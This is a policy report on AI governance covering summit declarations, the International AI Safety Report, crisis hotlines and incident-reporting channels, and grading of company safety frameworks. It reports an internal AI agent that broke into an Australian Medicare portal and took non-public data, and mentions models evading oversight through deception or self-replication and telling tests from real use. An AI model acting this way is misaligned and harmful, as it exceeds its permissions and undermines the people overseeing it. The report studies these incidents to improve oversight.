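The Seoul summit produced both the vaguest safety wording of the first two summits and the most precise wording of all four. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints the texts. On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the EU referred to a "broad spectrum of opportunities and challenges". On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that models might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in obtaining chemical or biological weapons. They also described models that could escape human oversight through deception or "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning that a model copies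 itself and adjusts to new conditions without permission. Laboratories can test models for both kinds of risk. The smaller group, made up of close allies, wrote the vaguer text, so limiting the number of countries does not guarantee precise wording.

The ministers also planned to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would become severe unless developers took precautions, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The UK government's press release from the same day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, opened with the stronger claim that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Further down, it used the ministers' weaker phrase. Someone who read only the opening would have expected more from Paris than the ministers had promised.

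The Paris statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) contains no thresholds. The only dangers it calls risks are "the risks of AI to information integrity". It doesn't mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, though it lists "safe" among the qualities AI should have. The signatories commended the earlier summits and took note of the voluntary commitments made there.

The Paris text is more concrete about other subjects. Its signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency and supported a network of observatories to study AI and jobs. John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, noted in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* that the declaration reflected concerns about sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and the future of work. The governments had changed the subject, and a judge who looks only for vague wording could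 miss this.

Even the words "risk" and "safety" are gone from the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). Its nearest thing to a threat list is the remark that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The text is only a few pages long but uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it.

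| Text | Who accepted it | Dangers named | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | None in particular | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Yes | Yes | No |
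| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Harm to "information integrity" | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The language became more specific between Bletchley and the Seoul ministerial meeting, then much less specific, while the number of countries grew from 28 to 87. The Paris and New Delhi counts come from lists that the Canadian and Indian governments published.

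Each text is level 1 for the governments that accepted it, and the Paris statement is level 0 for the two that refused it. New Delhi's declaration is also level 1 as a text, but it has no threat list to rate.

Leaders had little to do with the wording of the Paris and New Delhi statements. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows that all EU member states had voted to endorse the Paris statement by 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened. The draft in the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated eight days before the New Delhi summit, is almost word for word the final text. Fortune (2026) reported that the declaration came out a day later than expected, but since the text barely changed, the extra time probably went on collecting endorsements. Anyone who wants to know what a summit changed should therefore look at the weeks of drafting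 as well as the two days of speeches.

### The two refusals in Paris

The United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign in Paris. JD Vance, the vice-president, attacked "excessive regulation" in his speech there, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that The Times had reported three American conditions: no mention of existential risk, of AI's environmental impact or of the United Nations. Heise's *AI summit in Paris* cited a Politico report that the Americans objected to wording about "sustainable" and "inclusive" AI.

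These reports fit what happened next. The Paris text refers to the UN and to making AI sustainable but does not mention existential risk. A year later the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which does not mention the UN or contain the words "sustainable" or "inclusive". If The Times was right, the French either gave way on existential risk or had never planned to include it. In the second case, nobody gave anything up by leaving it out, and an outsider cannot tell which happened without the early drafts.

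In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, Twycross (2025), a government minister, wrote that Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration because it "did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. By that standard Britain should also have refused the New Delhi text, which has even less about national security, but Britain endorsed it. Tasioulas thought Britain refused in Paris because it wanted to stay close to the United States and disliked precautionary regulation, though the prime minister's spokesperson said the government was not aware of the American reasons. The New Delhi signature fits Tasioulas's explanation better, because by then the United States was signing too. Or Britain may simply have stopped expecting much from summit texts.

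Of the Bletchley countries, the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye were missing from the first Paris list. Being absent from a list is weaker evidence than a public refusal, and the French presidency expected more countries to sign after the summit closed.

### Later use of the wording

The Bletchley signatories agreed to build "respective risk-based policies", which lets each country decide what that means. Britain hosted the summit, so it is a fair place to look for results. According to Ritchie and colleagues, its government had still not legislated on the development of frontier AI by mid-2025. In a July 2025 letter, Twycross called legislation an "ambition", and the government now wants an international agreement first.

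The Seoul ministers' concern about weapons more clearly matches what companies have done. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The ministers' text describes a very similar danger, but the similarity doesn't show that the text influenced the companies. Some developers had published safety frameworks before Seoul, as the British press release acknowledged, and they could have chosen the same danger without the ministers. Joint testing by national safety institutes may provide better evidence of the talks' effects.

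### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley countries also agreed to support a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. A week later, a British minister told Parliament that the report would build a "shared understanding of the capabilities and risks". The British government commissioned the work, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second in February 2026.

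An independent team of writers has full control of the report's content. Governments nominate experts to an advisory panel that gives the chair "technical feedback only", but they do not write or approve the report. Each edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. At the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The AI report's writers can be blunter because no government can block a sentence, but this also lets any government disown what they write.

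This makes the report hard to place on the scale. The pledge to produce it is at level 3, because the writers have delivered it on time for three summits. Without the talks, the report probably would not exist, at least in this form, because a university would have struggled to persuade China and 29 other countries to nominate advisers. But no government has accepted the wording of the findings, so they are not an agreed text.

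*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists panel nominees from 30 countries, including an official from the US Commerce Department. The 2026 panel had nominees from 29 countries, without the United States, which declined to back the new edition. Many American academics and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, still took part as writers or reviewers. The 2026 edition's phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations" includes the EU, the OECD and the UN.

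Both editions divide the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, and both cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, loss of control and jobs. The 2026 edition drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. Bengio wrote that the change followed long consultation and was made partly to avoid duplicating the UN's new panel. The narrower list is closer to Bletchley's and easier to test, but it leaves out several subjects that governments emphasised in Paris.

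Experts still disagree about how fast the danger is growing and how strong the evidence is. The 2025 edition says its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The 2026 edition still says that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at the same rate or "accelerate dramatically". It expresses more confidence about cyberattacks, for which there is evidence of real misuse, than about biological weapons, where companies could not rule out the danger. It also warns that testing has become less reliable because more models can tell a test from real use. The two editions therefore provide a common list of dangers but no common estimate of their size.

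An annual report on AI also goes out of date quickly. Writing for the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI announced results for its o3 model that were much better than any the report described. Bengio had to add a note asking readers to bear this in mind. To keep up, the team has since published shorter papers between editions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, covered new capabilities in October, and Bengio and colleagues covered safeguards in November. In February 2026 the second edition reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Agents now often finish tasks that take a day or more.

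Governments have promised to use the report. In Seoul, leaders expressed an intention to use such assessments "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". Panel members are also supposed to "share and promote the findings" at home, according to *International AI Safety Report*, a UK government notice listing them. But the Paris and New Delhi declarations do not mention the report, and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the Paris organisers moved discussion of it to a back room. Ashwini Vaishnaw, a minister in the Indian government, which hosted the 2026 summit, signed a foreword that praised the report's practical approaches, including "dangerous capability thresholds". Two weeks later, the summit adopted a declaration that did not mention them. The promise to use the report stays at level 1 until a government traces a law, a testing rule or a budget to the report.

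### The UN scientific panel

The UN's panel has a broader mandate and a stronger political basis, because the General Assembly appoints its members. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Russia, China and European countries voted in favour. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of an expert Russia had nominated.

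The debate showed that the members had settled little about the panel's purpose. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that China wanted it to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries with less AI expertise, as a "core issue". Iran wanted developing countries to have a stronger voice. One speaker urged the experts to "agree between themselves" on how to use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those rules. This advice is sensible because a panel that reports only what every member accepts can easily leave every contested danger off its list.

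The panel has an owner, a procedure and a yearly deadline, which puts it at level 2, and each annual report it delivers counts as level 3. As a shared threat assessment, it lacks American support, as does Bengio's report. The American government, which has jurisdiction over most of the leading AI developers, opposed the panel and declined to back Bengio's report.

### When vague wording helps

One argument for vague texts is that rivals will keep signing them. The endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration include Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the United States and Cuba, which would probably not all accept a precise list of AI dangers. Agreement is difficult partly because countries have different needs. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for China's World Internet Conference, describes differences in countries' development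 and priorities as an obstacle to cooperation. A government whose main problem is getting access to AI has little reason to sign a text about models that copy themselves.

Vague wording can also lead to more precise wording. At Bletchley, governments agreed on "issues of control", and six months later ministers spelled out what this might mean. Of the 28 Bletchley countries, all but Brazil, China and Ireland accepted the more precise version. China's absence matters most because of its AI companies. The British press release gave no reason for it, so it would be wrong to assume that the wording was the cause.

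Critics of the Paris statement thought it had sacrificed too much substance to win signatures. Ó hÉigeartaigh called the leaked version "vague" and "fluffy", and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged countries not to sign because it was extremely vague, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. More seriously, a vague text can hide disagreement about whether the danger deserves attention at all. In Paris Vance said, "I am not here to talk about AI safety", yet a year later in New Delhi his government endorsed the same declaration as Britain, which calls AI security a priority. Someone who saw only the list of endorsers could easily mistake this for consensus.

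Ó hÉigeartaigh's RUSI commentary proposed moving security from the summits to narrower talks. He argued that no leading country wants criminals or terrorists to take over powerful models, and that the United States would accept a short agenda on this more readily than one that also covered inclusion and the environment. He also thought that restoring Bletchley's goals at the Indian summit would weaken the results on every subject. The New Delhi Declaration is consistent with his fear, although the hosts never tried the combination he warned against.

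Vague wording can be useful or harmful, usually depending on what happens after signing. A loose phrase does little harm if somebody has the job of making it precise by a certain date. The Bletchley countries had a second summit to prepare for and had asked for a scientific report. The Seoul ministers set themselves a deadline for thresholds, and outsiders could see that the Paris statement did not meet it. The New Delhi signatories recognised a voluntary platform for sharing technical tools but asked nobody to define the "potential security aspects".

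The hosts of the Geneva summit in June 2027 could run a simple check by asking every government to accept by name the two dangers in the Seoul ministerial statement. If China and the United States both agreed, the vague texts of Paris and New Delhi would look like a reasonable compromise to keep the two countries in the summit series. Refusals would show which governments had been relying on the vagueness.

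## Judging hotlines and incident channels

A hotline is easy to announce. It costs little to install, and outsiders can't see whether anybody sits at the other end. To tell a working line from a press release, a judge can ask five things:

1. Who answers, at what hours and with what authority? A working line has a named office on each side, with staff on duty day and night who can act on a message or quickly reach somebody who can.
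2. What event triggers a message? If the two sides have not agreed on this, either can decide after an incident that it did not count.
3. What must the receiver do? The duty might be to acknowledge a message within an hour, or to pass it to a minister the same day.
4. Do the two sides test the line? Officials change jobs and phone numbers, and a test finds the gap on a quiet day.
5. Has anybody used the line in a real emergency, and did the other side answer?

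Tests show that a line still deserves its level 2 rating, but only real use brings it to level 3.

An agreed trigger matters more for a notification channel than for a crisis line. A crisis line lets two governments discuss something both can already see, such as a fleet on the move, so leaders can decide for themselves when to use it. A notification channel carries news that only one side has, such as an AI agent breaking out of a test. Without an agreed trigger, it relies on governments being willing to report their own embarrassing news.

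An unused hotline is hard to judge because there may have been no emergency, or there may have been one and nobody called. Evaluators can list the events that should have prompted a message and check whether anyone sent one.

### The Washington-Moscow line

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 persuaded the United States and the Soviet Union that their leaders needed a faster way to reach each other. Their *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) required each government to keep a direct link working continuously and to ensure "prompt delivery to its head of government" of any message from the other leader. Under an annex, each country gave the other four sets of telegraph equipment and a year's supply of spare parts. Messages went out in the sender's own language, and a radio circuit was the backup for the cable. Each side also had to name an agency responsible for passing on messages in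 time.

The line carried text, so leaders had time to translate a message and think about it. Operators tested it every hour.

The hotline agreement did not list triggers for using the line or oblige either leader to reply. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the United States had argued in December 1962 that it was neither necessary nor desirable to specify every situation in advance. It suggested keeping the line for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal diplomacy. Leaving the triggers open was reasonable for a crisis line between two heads of government.

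President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the Moscow-Washington hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. The clearest example came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship Liberty. Johnson told Moscow that American carrier aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate, and Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president. The aircraft could easily have looked like an American attack, and the warning reached the people most likely to misread the flights. The two governments used the hotline again in the war of 1973.

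The United States and the Soviet Union also kept spending money on the hotline. They agreed in 1971 to add satellite circuits, which began working in 1978, and in 1984 to add fax machines, which began working in 1986. FAS concludes that the line "has proved its worth". It is certainly at level 3. Nobody can show that it prevented a war, because the two governments could have sent the same messages more slowly through their embassies. But the line was meant to make communication faster, and in 1967 it did.

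### The cyber line of 2013

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended the idea to cyberattacks. Their joint statement, archived by the American Presidency Project, set up three channels. The two countries' computer emergency response teams, which deal with attacks on networks, would exchange technical information. Officials could send urgent questions through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, created in 1987. For the worst cases, a direct line would connect senior officials in the White House and the Kremlin.

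On paper this was a better design than the 1963 line, because more serious incidents went to more senior people. The risk reduction centres already had staff on duty around the clock, at the State Department in Washington and the Ministry of Defence in Moscow. The senior line was assigned to the American cybersecurity coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, according to a White House description reprinted by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The trigger was defined more loosely, as "cybersecurity incidents of national concern". The governments could put questions to each other quickly, but neither promised to answer.

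The first known use came more than three years later, on 31 October 2016, when the Obama administration warned Russia about hacking aimed at state election systems, eight days before the American presidential election. The message seems to have gone through the risk reduction centres as an email, according to *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016), though many news reports described a "red phone". According to a senior official quoted by NBC Philadelphia, the message told Moscow that international law applies in cyberspace and included the sentence "We will hold Russia to those standards."

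Moscow replied, but an American official called the response "noncommittal", according to CyberScoop. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, later told Congress that the activity "seemed to have curtailed". This is weak evidence that the line worked. The United States had publicly accused Russia on 7 October, more than three weeks before the message, so the accusation could have caused the drop. The hackers may also have finished.

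The line reached level 3 because the Americans used it and the Russians replied. It carried messages reliably, as designed. But the two governments had created it to prevent misunderstanding, and in 2016 the Americans believed that Russia was interfering deliberately, so they saw no misunderstanding to clear up. A line can correct a false belief about what the other side is doing, but it can do no more than carry a threat when the belief is true.

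### Calls that China declined

The United States and China agreed in 2008 to open a telephone link between their defence ministries. The two sides have used it for scheduled conversations, but it has a poor record in emergencies. Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had tried the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

The best-known refusal came in February 2023. On 4 February an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States and that Washington said was spying. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry later explained that the United States had used force and had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

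The equipment worked, and both sides knew whom to call. Diplomats from the two countries were still talking, and their top envoys met in Munich two weeks later. So the refusal was a decision about one channel, and anyone who checked only whether the line existed would have missed it.

China suspended several kinds of military talks in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023, and the two defence ministers spoke the following April. These military lines are at level 2. Routine calls in calm periods don't raise the rating much, since a government that planned to go silent in a crisis would take those calls too. Calls during tense weeks are much better evidence that a government will answer in a crisis.

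### The UN contact directory

Many states would not know whom to call during a cyberattack, so UN members agreed in 2023 to set up a directory of contact points, in talks that also covered voluntary cyber norms. The directory opened in May 2024, and more than 100 states have named diplomatic or technical contacts. UN staff run regular "ping" tests, messaging the contacts to see who replies.

The directory does well on the first and fourth questions. It tells a government which office to contact, and the tests show which entries have gone stale. It does much less on the second and third. Participation is voluntary, each state decides which incidents deserve a message, and no state has to help a caller. An answered ping shows only that somebody reads the inbox. The same official might need a week of approvals before answering a real question about an attack from his country's territory. The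 directory is at level 2, and answered pings do not move it higher. It would move higher if there were a published case in which a state used it during an incident and received a useful reply.

### Why governments leave lines unanswered

The simplest reason a hotline call goes unanswered is that the officer on duty may not have permission to speak. If the officer needs approval from political leaders who have not yet decided what they think, silence is the officer's safest course, but the caller can mistake it for hostility. Governments can address this by agreeing in advance on a first reply that anyone on duty can send, such as a confirmation that the message has arrived and that leaders will see it by a certain time.

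A government can also use silence as leverage when the other side wants the line more, withholding contact as a punishment and restoring it as a concession. China did roughly this between 2022 and 2023. The restored contacts counted as an achievement of the November 2023 summit, although they mostly brought back what had existed before August 2022. Anyone judging a reopened line should compare it with the contacts that existed before the suspension. Otherwise a government can get credit repeatedly for closing and reopening the same line.

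A hotline may also encourage risk-taking. Chinese analysts have compared hotlines to seat belts for a speeding driver. From Beijing's point of view, American ships and aircraft near China's coast are the danger, and a reliable hotline would make the Americans more comfortable sending them. Economists call this moral hazard, as when people with insurance take less care.

The argument is logically sound, and a made-up example shows when it would hold. Suppose that two navies have 10 dangerous encounters a year and each has a 2% chance of turning into a fight. That is 0.2 expected fights a year. A hotline halves the chance to 1%. If the number of encounters stays the same, the expected number of fights falls to 0.1. If the navies feel safer and have 20 encounters, it returns to 0.2, and with 25 it rises to 0.25. The line therefore reduces the danger as long as:

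encounters with the line × chance of a fight with the line < encounters without the line × chance of a fight without the line

A hotline that halves the chance that an encounter escalates would do harm only if it more than doubled the number of encounters. That seems like a large increase, since navies choose their patrols for many reasons besides the quality of the hotline. These numbers are invented, though, and a hotline that cut the chance by only a tenth would do harm once encounters rose by more than about 11%. A government that fears this effect might still accept a hotline if the other side also agreed to limit encounters.

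Governments have a further reason to keep quiet about AI incidents. Warning a rival that a model has escaped from a test reveals something about what the model can do and how poorly its developer protects it. The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 will have to overcome this reluctance.

### The Medicare portal breach

A 2026 incident in Australia shows what happens when no channel exists. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age*, reconstructed the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister gave to parliament.

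OpenAI had asked an internal AI agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the portal and took both public and non-public data.

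OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of past training and test runs. At 2.42am on 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the message on the afternoon of Friday 11 September. They confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email.

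| Stage | Dates | Days | What would have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not yet recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Monitoring of AI agents during internal training and tests |
| OpenAI knows, but Australia does not | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | A deadline for a first, incomplete warning |
| Services Australia has the email, but the Prime Minister's office does not know | 10 to 19 September | 9 | A contact point with staff on duty and a duty to alert senior officials |

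Most reporting deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an incident. With a 72-hour deadline, Australia would have received a warning by about 15 August instead of 10 September, which is 26 days sooner but still eight weeks after the breach. More than half of the delay came before OpenAI noticed anything, so companies need a duty to monitor for incidents as well as to report them.

The month after 12 August is the hardest to excuse. OpenAI knew that a government server would carry out instructions from strangers who had no account or password, and the people running the server did not. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Bot Mutiny, a site that covers AI incidents, reports in *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) that the company had wanted to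 finish investigating so that it could send a detailed account, and that it accepted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A rule could settle this by requiring a short notice within a day or so, naming the system and the flaw, and a full report later.

High-level contact did not make up for the missing procedure. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and Marles said Altman did not mention the breach.

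#### Choosing the trigger

A rule that required companies to report only "serious harm" would probably have failed, because a company could honestly have decided that it had nothing to report. OpenAI said in its email that it had no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or stolen passwords, and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later described the direct implications as minor.

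A trigger based on what the AI system did would have worked better. For example, a rule could require a report whenever an AI agent enters a computer system outside its developer's control without permission. OpenAI could have applied that rule on 12 August without estimating the damage, and an outside auditor could have checked compliance the same way. Such a rule would produce more reports, many of them trivial, and the receiving office would need enough staff to sort them.

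A related trigger could have worked even earlier if a company that discovered one break-in had to tell governments that it was searching for others. OpenAI began looking through its older runs after the Hugging Face break-in in July. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published a notice about that incident on 24 July, so the right agency already knew about it seven weeks before the email reached the wrong inbox. Had OpenAI been required to report its search, the agency could have asked about Australian systems in July.

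#### Whether any international body had the job

The AI summits, the UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue did not create any duty to report incidents. The network of national AI safety institutes, to which Australia belongs, shares research and testing methods and has no emergency role. The EU's AI Act does require companies with the most capable models to report serious incidents to European authorities, but Australia is outside the EU. An American official could have used the UN cyber directory to find a contact in Canberra, but the directory is for governments, and the information was in a company's files.

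Governments have had such duties for other dangers for decades. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, states adopted a convention that requires a government to report a nuclear accident to the International Atomic Energy Agency and any country it may affect. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must report a possible international health emergency to the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing it. Both rules put the duty on the state where the event occurs. An AI version would work only if the state first required its companies to report to it, so a warning from OpenAI, for example, would have to go through Washington to reach Canberra. Letting companies warn the affected country directly, with a copy to their own government, would be faster, and safer when the two governments are on bad terms.

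#### Australia's own fix

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. The review recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). This is weaker than the headline of Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The recommendations set no reporting rule or start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted, and the government says the details will come in a bill next year. The new regulator would be able to punish companies that do not "rapidly" notify it of cyber incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026),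 but "rapidly" will need to be defined in hours.

The recommendations get the trigger roughly right. They mention "misaligned behaviour", meaning that an AI system acts against its developer's intentions, and cyber incidents that AI agents cause. They also ask for ways to encourage reports of near misses, including legal protection for companies that come forward. This protection matters because a developer that expects punishment for every admission will search its records less eagerly, and Australia learned of the breach only because OpenAI reviewed old runs.

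Even a channel with a trigger, a receiver and a legal duty to report may not produce prompt warnings. The best evidence for this is Services Australia's own record. The agency must report serious leaks of personal data to the country's privacy regulator. Auditors found that between 2018–19 and 2024–25 it made 117 of 165 such reports (71%) 50 or more days after becoming aware of the incident, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI's 29-day delay was shorter than the delay in any of those 117 cases.

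The Australian government could cheaply test whether its new arrangement works better. It could ask a developer to send a realistic but fictional warning at 2.42 on a Saturday morning, without telling the duty staff, and compare how long the news takes to reach the National Cyber Security Coordinator with the nine days it took in September.

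## Judging whether summit pledges were kept

A pledge to do something by a certain date is easier to judge than a hotline, because outsiders can look for the act itself. Most summit pledges still need some work before anyone can grade them, since negotiators tend to pack several promises into one sentence and leave out the date. A judge can proceed in four steps:

1. Split the pledge into separate acts that an outsider could confirm.
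2. Set a deadline for each act, using the next summit if the text gives no date.
3. Grade each signatory on each act.
4. Ask whether the signatories would have done the same without the summit.

### The G7 scoring method

Since 1996, researchers at the University of Toronto have graded how well governments keep their summit promises. Their G7 Research Group checks what members of the G7, a club of large rich democracies, did about the promises from their last summit. Sister groups cover the G20 and BRICS, a group of emerging economies. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) explains the grading rules.

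A sentence counts as a commitment only if it is precise enough to measure, concerns the future and has a verb that binds the leaders politically, such as "commit" or "pledge" but not "welcome" or "urge". A summit produces far more commitments than the researchers can check, so they choose a few priority ones, partly based on whether reliable information exists. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether leaders keep their vaguer promises.

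Each member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for work in progress and −1 for failure. Graders normally count what a government did between one summit and the next. If a thorough search finds nothing either way, the score is −1. The researchers average the scores and sometimes convert the average into a percentage:

percentage = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

Suppose ten members sign a pledge. Five finish the job and score +1, three only start it and score 0, and two do nothing and score −1. The average is (5 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.3, which converts to 65%. A newspaper reader would probably take this to mean that 65% of the members kept the pledge, but only half of them did so fully. The percentage would also be 65% if three members had finished and seven had only started, or if six had finished, one had started and three had done nothing. If all ten had started and none had finished,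 it would be 50%. Mexico got 50% on the G20's promises from its emergency summit of March 2020 because its average score was zero. It is better to publish the number of members at each score alongside the percentage.

The Toronto method does not test whether the summit made a difference. A government that fulfils a promise by chance can still get +1, because the manual does not require strict causality. Evidence that an official linked the action to the summit adds weight but is not required. The rule about missing evidence is reasonable for a promise to publish something, but it is too harsh for promises that governments or companies may fulfil in secret, such as sharing test results with an intelligence agency, for which "unknown" is a fairer grade.

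### The Seoul company commitments

On 21 May 2024, 16 technology companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. The UK government (2024) called the agreement "a world-first", partly because Chinese and Emirati companies had joined. The commitments are voluntary, but under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company was to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

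A safety framework is a document in which a company explains how it will look for dangerous abilities in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Under the Seoul text, companies had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how they chose them. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They could change their approach later, but had to publish their reasons.

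Some of the other promises are impossible to grade. The companies said they would "continually invest" in their ability to meet the commitments but did not name an amount. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in their risk assessments, so a company that involves no outsiders could keep this promise by saying so.

The list of signatories later grew to 20. Officials added more names on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and first proposed such frameworks in 2023, tracks which companies have published one. The March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed 12 companies, and METR listed the same 12 in December. METR's web page *Frontier AI Safety Policies*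 names six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

If the 12 publishers score +1, IBM and Samsung 0, and the other six −1, the average is 0.3, or 65%, the same as in the invented example. This scoring is slightly generous to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which published a draft in time but didn't finish it until August 2025. If xAI scores 0, the figure is 62.5%.

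Publishing a document was the easiest part of the pledge. METR also recorded what the 12 frameworks contained, and fewer of them contain the more demanding promises. The last row combines the company lists from the other rows.

| What the Seoul text asked for | Signatories that had it in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| A published framework | 12 of 20 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 of 20 |
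| Conditions for halting a release | 9 of 20 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 20 |
| All four | 6 of 20 |

Six companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had conditions for halting both a release and development. Five others had conditions for only one of these. If the judge scores only the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high, the six get +1, the five get 0 and the remaining nine get −1. The average is −0.15, or 42.5% on a scale from 0% to 100%, so the result depends heavily on which act the judge scores.

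### Grades for the frameworks

The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, graded the original 16 signatories nine days after the deadline. It found ten had failed to fulfil every component of the pledge in public. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−, and six companies got an F. The graders thought all the companies' risk thresholds were vague, though they praised several companies for covering biological weapons and cyberattacks.

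Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, studied the 12 published frameworks in much more detail. They scored each one from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. One researcher did the initial scoring for the first three groups and a second did it for governance, then two more checked the scores for consistency. Firm promises ("we will") earned higher scores than loose ones ("we may consider").

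The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These are low scores against a standard drawn from industries that have had decades of accidents to learn from. The researchers also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk they would accept. Ten of them scored at least 50% on explaining how they decide whether to release a model. None promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.

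Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a company could score highly without doing what its document promised. They point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety documentation, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They disclose this and publish their reasons for each score, so readers can check the scores.

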